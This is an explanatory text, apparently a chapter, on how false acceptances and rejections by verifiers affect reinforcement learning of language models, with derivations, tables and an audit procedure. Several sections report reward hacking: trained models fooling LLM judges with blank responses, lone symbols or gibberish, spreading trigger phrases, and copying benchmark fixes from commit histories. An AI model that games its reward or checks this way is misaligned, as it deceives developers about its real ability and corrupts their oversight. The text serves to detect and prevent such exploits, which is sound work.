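Learning from wrong responses requires knowing which ones are wrong, and verifiers make mistakes. A verifier makes a false acceptance when it marks a wrong response correct, and a false rejection when it marks a correct response wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the type of error matters more than the error rate. A random error depends only on whether the response is correct, so every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted. A systematic error depends on something else about the response, such as its format or a particular phrase. The verifier accepted response 7 to the pencil problem because its two mistakes cancelled out, which is a systematic error. Training can make responses that exploit a systematic error more common, but it can't raise the chance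 that a random error occurs.

### Random errors shrink the gradient

Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong response with probability f and rejects a correct one with probability n. If r is 1 for a truly correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the average mark for a response is

(1 − n)r + f(1 − r) = f + (1 − f − n)r.

Averaging over the model's responses gives the acceptance rate, ρ̃ = f + (1 − f − n)ρ, where ρ is now the true pass rate. Since f and n don't depend on the model's parameters,

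∇ρ̃ = (1 − f − n) ∇ρ.

The expected policy gradient is therefore multiplied by 1 − f − n, which statisticians call Youden's index, J. With f = 0.05 and n = 0.1, J is 0.85, so the gradient keeps its direction but is 15% smaller. When J is 0, the marks carry no information, and when J is negative, training on them makes the model worse.

This holds even though the program trains on some wrong responses. The verifier in effect accepts a random 5% of all responses, plus another 85% of the correct ones. Training on a random sample of the model's own fresh responses has no effect on average, so only the extra correct ones move the model.

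These errors multiply the REINFORCE gradient by 0.85 on every prompt. Filtered fine-tuning with equally weighted prompts divides by the acceptance rate, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the marks, so errors also change how these methods weight prompts. The table shows the multiplier on ∇ρ for large numbers of responses, first with perfect marks and then with these error rates.

| Method | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
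|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.85 |
| Filtering, equal prompts | 100 → 14.5 | 10.0 → 6.3 | 2.00 → 1.79 | 1.11 → 1.04 |
| GRPO | 10.1 → 3.6 | 3.33 → 2.49 | 2.00 → 1.70 | 3.33 → 2.19 |

### A third of the training data can be wrong

The accepted responses can still be a poor training set when the prompts are hard. This verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones. On prompts with a true pass rate of 0.1, 9% of all responses are correct and accepted (0.9 × 0.1), and 4.5% are wrong and accepted (0.05 × 0.9), so a third of the accepted responses are wrong. On easier prompts, with a pass rate of 0.9, the shares are 81% and 0.5%, so only about 0.6% of the accepted responses are wrong.

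For the first step on a batch, this contamination only adds noise, because the randomly accepted responses have no average effect on the model. It does more harm when the program reuses the batch. The model then moves towards the fixed distribution of accepted responses, and the randomly accepted ones pull it back towards the frozen copy that wrote them. If the pass rate starts at 10%, fitting that distribution exactly gives a true pass rate of 67%, whereas it would give 100% if every response were marked correctly.

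New rounds can repair this if the errors are random each time. An exact round multiplies the odds of a correct response by (1 − n)/f, which is 18 here, so the true pass rate rises from 10% to 67%, 97% and 99.8% over three rounds. But a deterministic verifier repeats its mistakes. If it always accepts the same wrong responses, then once the model fits the first batch exactly, the verifier accepts every response and the true pass rate stays at 67%. Real training falls between these cases, because it fits the batch imperfectly and long responses rarely recur word for word.

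### GRPO on prompts the model cannot solve

With reliable marks, GRPO gets no signal from a prompt that the model never solves. With f = 0.05, at least one of the eight responses is falsely accepted in 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of groups. In most of these groups exactly one is accepted, and it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, while the other wrong responses get −0.38. These effects cancel over many groups, since every wrong response is equally likely to be falsely accepted, but each update still strongly reinforces an arbitrary mistake.

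DAPO's dynamic sampling concentrates this noise because it replaces groups whose responses all get the same mark. Suppose the model never solves half of the prompts and solves the other half 50% of the time. With perfect marks, the unsolvable prompts never enter the batch, but with these error rates they make up a quarter of it. False rejections also bring in prompts that the model always solves. With n = 0.1, 57% of their groups contain at least one false rejection, and a lone rejected response gets an advantage of −2.65 although it is correct.

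Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how the pattern of random errors affects GRPO. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 small Python problems with three unit tests each, inverting test results at random, and evaluated it with the true tests. When they inverted all the results in a group together, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the clean run up to an error rate of 20% and within about two points at 30%, then fell substantially at 40%. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so the average update is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, where p is the error rate. A group with identical marks still produces no update after inversion.

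Errors on individual responses did more damage than errors on whole groups. The best validation reward was 0.900 in the clean run. At an error rate of 10%, it was 0.891 with whole-group errors, 0.864 when errors inverted the rewards of individual responses, and 0.854 when they inverted single test results. This fits the calculation above, because independent errors add noise from groups that would otherwise contribute no gradient. The evidence is limited because the runs with individual errors used only two random seeds each and the validation set had 90 problems. With whole-group errors at a rate of 20%, the 95% interval still allows a loss of 2.9 points.

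### What a mislabelled pair does in DPO

Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects response 1 to the pencil problem, which is correct, and wrongly accepts response 8, which ends with 84 − 30 = 64. DPO may then train the model to prefer response 8 over response 1. Since the two responses differ only in the final subtraction, the pair mostly teaches the model to get that subtraction wrong.

DPO's weighting makes reversed pairs more harmful as training continues. As the model learns from correctly labelled pairs to prefer correct responses, the weight of those pairs falls and the weight of reversed pairs rises. When a correctly labelled pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, the weight of a reversed pair with an equal and opposite implicit reward margin has risen to 0.73.

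Fully reversed pairs are rare with a verifier, however, because they require two errors. A single error usually produces a pair in which both responses are correct or both are wrong. The table shows how often each type of pair occurs when f = 0.05, n = 0.1 and the program draws one accepted and one rejected response at random.

| Accepted response | Rejected response | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
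|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | 65.9% | 85.7% | 51.0% |
| wrong | correct | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| wrong | wrong | 32.9% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| correct | correct | 0.8% | 9.0% | 48.4% |

In DPO, the gradients from pairs with two correct or two wrong responses cancel on average in the first step. Over repeated passes through fixed pairs, the model can learn these arbitrary preferences. When the two responses are similar, training can also make the preferred one less likely.

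Most studies of errors in DPO instead reverse human or model preferences at random. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found that performance fell significantly when 40% of the pairs were reversed. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO on partly reversed and clean pairs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After two passes, the win rate against the clean-label model fell from 50.0% to 34.5% as the share of reversed labels rose. The paper's own method, which gives unreliable pairs less weight, did better after one pass, but its win rate also fell, from 48.8% to 31.6%.

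Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents it, corrects for a known probability ε that a label is reversed. Its loss is

[(1 − ε) L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε L(y⁻, y⁺)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss with the preferred response first. On average over random reversals, this equals the loss on clean labels. But the subtracted term also prevents a pair's weight from reaching zero. At ε = 0.1 the weight never falls below 0.125, so the loss on a fixed pair can keep falling without limit. The correction also assumes reversed labels, whereas a verifier's errors mostly produce pairs with no right order.

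### Delay or lasting damage?

If random errors only shrink the gradient, longer training should make up for them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rate or Fate?* for a simplified model of GRPO, in which each prompt has a few possible ways of answering, each with its own probability. The difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is J divided by the standard deviation of the marks. The pass rate eventually reaches 1 if J is positive and falls to 0 if J is negative. They estimate that training takes about twice as long at J = 0.5 as it would without errors. False rejections mainly slow the final stage, when they make the remaining error shrink in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time.

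Gupta and Joshi's experiments on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model confirmed the change of direction at J = 0. The noisy runs didn't catch up with the clean run within two passes of training, though. The clean run scored 20.8, while runs at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference between the two noisy scores. For a group of eight at a true pass rate of 0.1 and J = 0.3, the multiplier on ∇ρ is 0.76 if all errors are false rejections and 0.60 if all are false acceptances.

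With a KL penalty, errors in the reward can permanently lower the pass rate, because they weaken the reward but leave the penalty unchanged. In the example with three answers and β = 0.5, the best policy has a pass rate of 0.76 with error-free marks and 0.70 with J = 0.85, however long training lasts. With β = 0.04, the difference would be negligible.

Other experiments show that tolerance of reward errors varies greatly between models and training setups. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B, trained with PPO, reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50% it learned nothing, as J = 0 predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs had a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes and no clipping.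 Restoring the clip recovered about six points in a short test.

### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction replaces a mark r̃ with (r̃ − f)/(1 − f − n), whose average equals the true reward. With f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. This correction requires both error rates and amplifies noise when 1 − f − n is small. The forward correction requires only n. It gives accepted responses a weight of n and rejected ones −(1 − n), here 0.2 and −0.8. Correct responses then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −(1 − f − n), so on average the update only pushes wrong responses down.

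For plain REINFORCE, both corrections only change the baseline and step size. The forward weights are the mark r̃ minus a fixed baseline of 1 − n, and the backward correction subtracts f and rescales. Random errors don't change the direction of the expected update, and neither do the corrections. GRPO's normalisation would cancel both corrections, as it does any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected weights after normalisation, in place of the usual advantages.

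Their experiments thus changed two things at once, accounting for the errors and dropping group normalisation. In one test, the verifier wrongly accepted 20% of wrong responses and wrongly rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on format. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3% before training, 17.6% with uncorrected GRPO, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Uncorrected GRPO lowered the score even though J was positive for both formats. It isn't clear how much each change contributed to the recovery. The forward weights resemble the combination that Zhu and colleagues found effective with reliable marks, in which correct responses have only a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. Training with the same fixed weights on clean marks would separate the two effects. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, the correction sometimes produced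 better results than training without errors, which suggests that the effects are worth separating.

With a real rule-based verifier, Cai and colleagues estimated n during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected responses. Using this estimate in the forward correction raised average scores on four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule alone. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) assumes an error rate instead of estimating it. With an assumed rate of 10%, its method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49% to 54% in 50 steps, while GRPO levelled off at 51% to 52%.

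### Wrong answer keys

An error in the stored answer affects every response to a prompt. The verifier rejects all correct responses and accepts wrong ones that match the stored answer, so n = 1 and J = −f. Training then lowers the true pass rate on that prompt, even if the verifier is reliable on average. A correction based on average error rates can't fix this, because it doesn't identify the prompts where the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

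Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this case. Earlier researchers had reported that a model learned well from answer keys that were all wrong. Zhu and Kang re-checked those keys, which came from a model's own supposedly wrong answers, and found that at least 16% were right. They removed the right ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the rest.

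| Share of wrong keys | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points below clean training, averaged over benchmarks |
| 50% | 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training with any of five modified algorithms |
| 100% | 9.8 points below clean training, averaged over benchmarks |

When all the answer keys were wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer than it had before training. Its average reward was 149% higher than in clean training, because the wrong keys were answers it already tended to give. The five algorithms included Dr. GRPO, DAPO and the forward correction with the true error rates.

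Replacing the keys with random numbers did even more harm, lowering scores below those of the untrained model. J alone doesn't predict this drop, since almost no response matches a random key, so J is close to zero. The drop may occur because GRPO gives the few chance matches the largest advantage.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals. These results differ from Plesner and colleagues' partly because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, while a wrong answer key stays wrong throughout training.

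### How an exploit spreads

Exploits are a more dangerous kind of systematic error because the model can use them on new prompts. Suppose 1% of the model's responses use an exploit that the verifier always accepts. The rest are honest attempts, and 30% of them succeed. After each round of filtered fine-tuning, each strategy's new share is its share of the accepted responses, so the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.33, per round.

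| Rounds | Responses using the exploit | Accepted | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 37.1% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 49.1% | 21.8% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 86.4% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 93.3% | 95.3% | 2.0% |

The acceptance rate rises in every round, so training appears to be succeeding. The initial error rates are also misleadingly low. At the start, the verifier accepts only 1.4% of wrong responses and rejects no correct ones, so J is 0.986. After four rounds, the same verifier accepts 64% of wrong responses.

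The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The exploit works on every prompt and never produces a correct answer. More generally, its odds grow by its acceptance rate divided by the success rate of honest attempts, so it disappears if honest attempts succeed more often.
- Honest attempts don't improve. This is the most pessimistic assumption. If they succeeded 90% of the time, the exploit would need 44 rounds to reach half of all responses.
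- The model reproduces the accepted mix of strategies exactly and carries it over to new prompts.
- The samples are so numerous that chance plays no role. In a small batch, a rare exploit may never appear.
- The program pools all accepted responses with equal weight.

The last assumption can understate the danger. Suppose the 30% success rate means the model always solves 30% of the prompts honestly and never solves the others. If the program samples eight responses per prompt and keeps one accepted response, the exploit's share rises to 16% after one round, compared with 3.3% if the program keeps every accepted response. Only the exploit can earn a reward on the prompts the model can't solve, and keeping one response per prompt gives those prompts more weight.

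Small on-policy steps are slower at first to make a rare exploit more common, for the same reason that they were slow to find a rare good action in Wang and colleagues' analysis.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such errors by training models on simple arithmetic tasks with a deliberately flawed verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy ended at 0.6% when the verifier accepted any response containing "python", compared with 85.6% when it marked correctly. When it accepted responses beginning with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't spread. The damage increased with the product of the trigger's initial frequency and its advantage, which also determines the policy gradient on the trigger's logit. Systematic false rejections also changed the model's behaviour. For example, the model switched to Chinese when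 the verifier rejected answers in English.

Using correct marks on some steps reduced the damage. With correct marks every tenth step, training was delayed instead of plateauing permanently. Preventing collapse required correct marks every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that the usual corrections need only error rates, but predicting the effect of a systematic error requires knowing its pattern.

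### When the reward is only a proxy

Russo gives a formula that covers both random and systematic errors. Let Q(a) be the chance that action a truly succeeds, and Q̃(a) the chance that the verifier accepts the result. One exact round of conditioning on acceptance changes the true success rate, to first order, by

√(Ĩ/I) × correlation(Q̃, Q)

times as much as a round with correct marks. Here I is the action-influence under the true reward, and Ĩ is the action-influence under the verifier's marks. A proxy reward can therefore help more than the true one if it distinguishes more sharply between actions, but a negative correlation makes the model worse.

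For complete responses, when errors are random and J is positive, the correlation between Q̃ and Q is exactly 1, because Q̃ = f + JQ. At a pass rate of 0.1, with f = 0.05 and n = 0.1, the formula gives 0.63. This matches the earlier calculation, in which one round raised the pass rate to 67% instead of 100%, a gain of 57 points instead of 90. In the exploit model, where the choice is between two strategies, the correlation is −1 and the formula gives −2.26. In the first round, conditioning on true success would raise the success rate from 29.7% to 30.0%, but conditioning on acceptance lowers it to 29.0%.

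Russo's example applies a threshold to a continuous reward. The initial policy chooses equally often among 100 slot-machine arms. One arm nearly always pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but mostly pay amounts near 0 or 1. If success means a payout above a moderately high threshold, the first arm usually succeeds and the others usually don't, so conditioning on success works better than using the true reward. If the threshold is too high, only the other 99 arms regularly exceed it.

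For a typical version of these arms (both parameters of the volatile arms' beta distributions are 0.5), one round with a threshold of 0.8 raises the good arm's share from 1% to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% under the true reward. A threshold of 0.99 lowers it to 0.24%. A developer who keeps only the responses with the highest reward-model scores takes the same risk, because those may be responses that the reward model scores erratically rather than the best ones.

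## Checking the verifier and the tasks before training

The effect of a verifier's errors depends on which responses it misgrades, and that depends on the model writing them. A published error rate is a poor guide for another model or another set of problems. An audit should use the model about to be trained, the actual training problems, and the temperature and answer format of the planned run. It also has to check the problems' answer keys and unit tests, because a wrong key or a badly written test causes grading errors even when the matching program works perfectly.

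### Relabelling a sample of responses

The core of the audit compares the verifier's marks with more reliable ones:

1. Have the model write eight responses to each training problem, or to a few thousand problems chosen at random, and run the verifier on all of them.
2. Sort the problems into groups by how many of the eight responses the verifier accepted.
3. Draw accepted and rejected responses at random from each group, preferably from different problems.
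4. Mix them, hide the verifier's marks, and have people or a stronger checking method label each response. The labellers should be free to report that the stored answer is wrong, and two of them should label some of the same responses to show how often they disagree.
5. Weight the results by the size of each group and calculate both error rates.

Let a be the share of responses in a group that the verifier accepts, q the share of checked acceptances that turn out wrong, and m the share of checked rejections that turn out correct. The false acceptance rate f and the false rejection rate n are then

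f = aq / [aq + (1 − a)(1 − m)] and n = (1 − a)m / [(1 − a)m + a(1 − q)].

The table shows an invented audit with three equally large groups and 200 checks of each kind per group.

| Accepted out of eight | Acceptance rate | Wrong among 200 accepted | Correct among 200 rejected | f | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10% | 24 | 6 | 1.4% | 23% |
| 3 to 5 | 50% | 6 | 20 | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| 6 to 8 | 90% | 1 | 80 | 7.0% | 4.3% |
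| All, weighted | 50% | – | – | 2.2% | 7.4% |

Without the weights, the same 1,200 labels would give 5.9% and 15.7%, because the audit deliberately oversamples rare kinds of response. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) checked their answer-matching program this way. The program agreed with blind hand labels on 195 of 200 responses (97.5%), or 99.7% after weighting. All five disagreements were correct answers that lacked the required box.

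Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers often have a strong language model label the responses and check a sample of its labels by hand. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label 8,000 responses to mathematics problems. On 1,000 examples that two people also labelled, the agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.93. This method works for ordinary responses but is less safe for finding exploits, because the language model may wrongly accept the same responses as the verifier. People should therefore read any accepted response that is unusually short or strange.

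### What a clean sample proves

Suppose people check 300 accepted responses and find no errors. If a share q of all accepted responses were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. At q = 1% this is 4.9%, so with 95% confidence the wrong share is below about 1%. When no errors are found, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of checks, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. One error in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 checks without an error.

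The calculation assumes that the responses are independent. Responses to the same problem often share a mistake, so 300 responses to 40 problems are much weaker evidence than 300 responses to 300 problems.

The bound also applies to the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which is not the false acceptance rate. If every rejected response is wrong and 1% of accepted responses are wrong, the false acceptance rate is 0.1% when the verifier accepts a tenth of all responses, but 8.3% when it accepts nine tenths, because it then rejects few wrong responses. In the invented audit, one error in 200 on the easy problems is compatible with a wrong share of up to 2.8%, and so a false acceptance rate of nearly 30%. To bound f directly, one has to collect 300 responses that the labellers found wrong and count how many the verifier accepts.

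Neither bound rules out a rare exploit. If one in 1,000 accepted responses uses an exploit, a sample of 300 misses it 74% of the time.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong number

A verifier's accuracy is the share of all responses it marks correctly:

accuracy = ρ(1 − n) + (1 − ρ)(1 − f),

where ρ is the true pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, a program that rejects everything is 99% accurate and teaches the model nothing.

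The verifier in the table is 95% accurate overall, and its accuracy is highest on the hardest problems, at 96%. But 12% of the responses it accepts on those problems are wrong, and it rejects nearly a quarter of the correct ones. Its accuracy is high there because most responses are wrong and easy to reject.

Verifiers with the same accuracy can also make opposite errors. At a pass rate of 10% and an accuracy of 95%, a verifier that makes only false rejections discards half of the correct responses, which leaves filtered fine-tuning with a small dataset that contains no wrong responses. A verifier that makes only false acceptances keeps every correct response and produces a larger dataset, but a third of it is wrong.

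### Answer matching in mathematics

Rule-based verifiers extract the final answer and compare it with the stored one, using hand-written rules for equivalent forms. They rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the accepted answers matched the stored ones, but the verifiers accepted only 86% of the correct responses on average, and as few as 78% on the hardest dataset. One verifier also accepted a smaller share of the correct responses from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. A false rejection rate measured at the start of training may therefore underestimate the rate at the end.

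In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), two language models rechecked 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected on Big-Math problems. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and a hand check of 200 found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract loosely describes it as false rejections in over 38% of model-generated responses. There were about a million responses in all, four for each of more than 250,000 problems. If nearly all of these contained an answer in the required form, the verifier rejected about 10% of the correct responses.

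The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the stored answer or the response, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. During GRPO training, about 20% of responses were correct but rejected by the verifier. Xu and colleagues had selected problems with low measured pass rates for this run, which probably raised the figure, since a problem can have a low pass rate because the verifier rejects correct answers to it. In one comparison, the verifier found no correct response for 50% of the prompts, while the recheck found none for 35%.

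Some developers check their verifiers before training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how its team examined the output of three mathematics verifiers by hand and dropped two. In the remaining checks, the team found a less obvious fault, in which parsing the stored answer could change the mathematical expression.

A common way to reduce false rejections is to have a language model recheck only the responses that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and reached an average of 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using rules alone. Because the recheck can only add acceptances, it may also introduce false ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how hard the answers are to verify. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with rule-based and model-based verifiers and concluded that a strong model-based verifier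 becomes very important when the data are harder to verify.

### Model judges

A language model used as a judge checks whether a response agrees with the stored answer. It tolerates differences in wording, but it can also accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting.

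They then gave a range of judges ten responses without content, including a blank, single punctuation marks and phrases that merely announce a solution. These are the acceptance rates on a dataset of questions from many subjects:

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| General-Verifier, trained for checking | 4.6% | 26.7% |
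| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Judge trained on empty openings | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zhao and colleagues trained the last judge on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 truncated solutions labelled as wrong. It still matched human judgements about as well as other good judges did. Asking a judge to reason step by step or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, but leaving the question out of the judge's prompt did. An average over many tests can also hide one serious weakness. For example, General-Verifier accepted a blank response to 66.8% of MATH problems.

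Some newer judges still accept responses that contain no solution. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B, a model from 2026, on 14 kinds of such responses. It rejected nearly all of them but accepted one, a lone symbol, on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 1.5% of problems.

Judges that give a verdict directly seem safer than those that write out their reasoning first. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the direct judges accepted at most about 1% of the main kinds of exploit. When the researchers trained a model against one of these judges, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout training.

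### Which weakness will a model find?

Fine-tuning a judge on labelled examples can improve its test results but make it easier to exploit during training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which then recognised 62% of the correct responses that the rule-based verifier had missed, up from 49%. After about 450 training iterations against this judge, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for the same responses fell, because the model had learned to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish that the judge accepted. The judge without the extra training caused no such collapse.

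Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges and found that the fine-tuned one accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. But training can reward an exploit only if the model also produces it, so they combine the two frequencies in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses using the exploit × share of those the judge accepts.

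An exploit's exposure is the average number of times per step that it would earn a reward at the start of training. With 256 responses per step, an exploit that appears in 4% of responses and works 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. An exploit that always works but appears in only one of every 10,000 responses has an exposure of 0.03.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on its own correct answers, mixed with exploits of all 14 kinds at different rates. They then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. The model began to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

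They also measured how well each number separated exploits that took hold from those that did not, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Exposure scored 0.974, the judge's acceptance rate 0.937, and the judge's accuracy 0.379. Higher accuracy did not protect against exploits in this comparison, but four judges are too few to prove that accurate judges are more dangerous.

The model learned exploits only on hard problems, where accepted responses are rare and GRPO gives each one an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Auditors should therefore check the problems with few accepted responses most closely.

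The experiment had to plant the exploits because the original model rarely produced them. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses contained any, and a random sample of 4,000 would have missed them all about two times in three. The audit should therefore relabel ordinary responses and also test which constructed responses without content the verifier accepts. If no response without content appears among 4,000 samples from the model, the frequency of such responses is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, and even an exploit that always works would start with an exposure below 0.2.

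That result would be reassuring for a run of this size, but exposure predicts only how a run starts. In three runs, a second exploit with an initial exposure of 0.89 to 1.46 later displaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Longer runs and larger models might also produce exploits outside the 14 kinds.

### Unit tests as rewards

For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a set of tests. The best evidence about the quality of such tests comes from OpenAI's audits of two evaluation sets, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Both contain real software problems from code repositories, with tests taken from the original fixes. The audits did not cover training data, but training tasks built the same way would have the same flaws.

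OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% were found to be flawed. OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Bad tests make a task look hard, so flawed tasks are overrepresented in this group and the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the full set. The 82 flawed tasks do show that at least 16% of the full set is flawed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the problem description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for unrequested features.

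OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the full set), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The true share could be higher because the unflagged tasks were not reviewed as closely. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who audited the whole set alone, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, not counting those with tests that are too easy to pass.

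The tests also accepted wrong solutions. Engineers named low coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while agents named it in 4.1%. A reviewer has to imagine a wrong solution to notice this fault, and agents may be worse at that. The best models by then passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if about 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken and passed.

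These sets include only tasks whose tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix, so an audit needs two further checks of the tests. Running them on a second correct solution, written without sight of the reference, shows whether they are too strict, and running them on a deliberately incomplete one shows whether they are too weak. The audit should also cover the environment the model works in, because no test can detect that a correct fix was copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

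### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect answer checker would accept response 7 to the pencil problem, which is right by luck. Such responses are hard to count because counting them requires judging their reasoning. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) used a language model to judge whether each response's reasoning supported its answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 vision-language model, with rewards based either on the final answer alone or on the answer plus one of three checks on the reasoning. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

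| Reward | Correct answer | Correct and supported | Correct but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7% |
| Final answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Plus a score for each step | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Plus a judge's score for each response | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% |
| Plus a judge's ranking of accepted responses | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

Nearly all of the gain from rewarding the final answer came from correct answers that the reasoning did not support. The true rate of bad reasoning is probably higher than the judge found, because it mainly checked whether the reasoning's conclusion matched the stated answer. Response 7 would pass this check because its faulty arithmetic ends in 54.

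The step-by-step scores came from a separate reward model, which helped early in training but became less useful as the trained model's responses changed. A judge that scores every response worked better but requires an extra model call for each one. The ranking method requires only one call per prompt. Both judges used a text version of the problem, so they could not detect a misread image.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. They prove that, with large groups, GRPO then gives correct reasoning a positive average advantage and faulty reasoning a negative one. If α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and a fifth of responses contain correct reasoning, the average advantages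 are +0.97 and −0.24.

In this example, 57% of the accepted responses have faulty reasoning, and each gets the same advantage, +1.18, as a response with sound reasoning. The proof also treats all faulty reasoning as one category, but a particular shortcut that works 60% of the time beats the average success rate of 42%, so training reinforces it even while faulty reasoning in general declines. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on mathematics, using another model to judge the reasoning, and found that the share of problems solved with correct reasoning did rise. The two studies used different models and tasks, so someone has to read a sample of a new project's accepted responses to learn which result applies to it.

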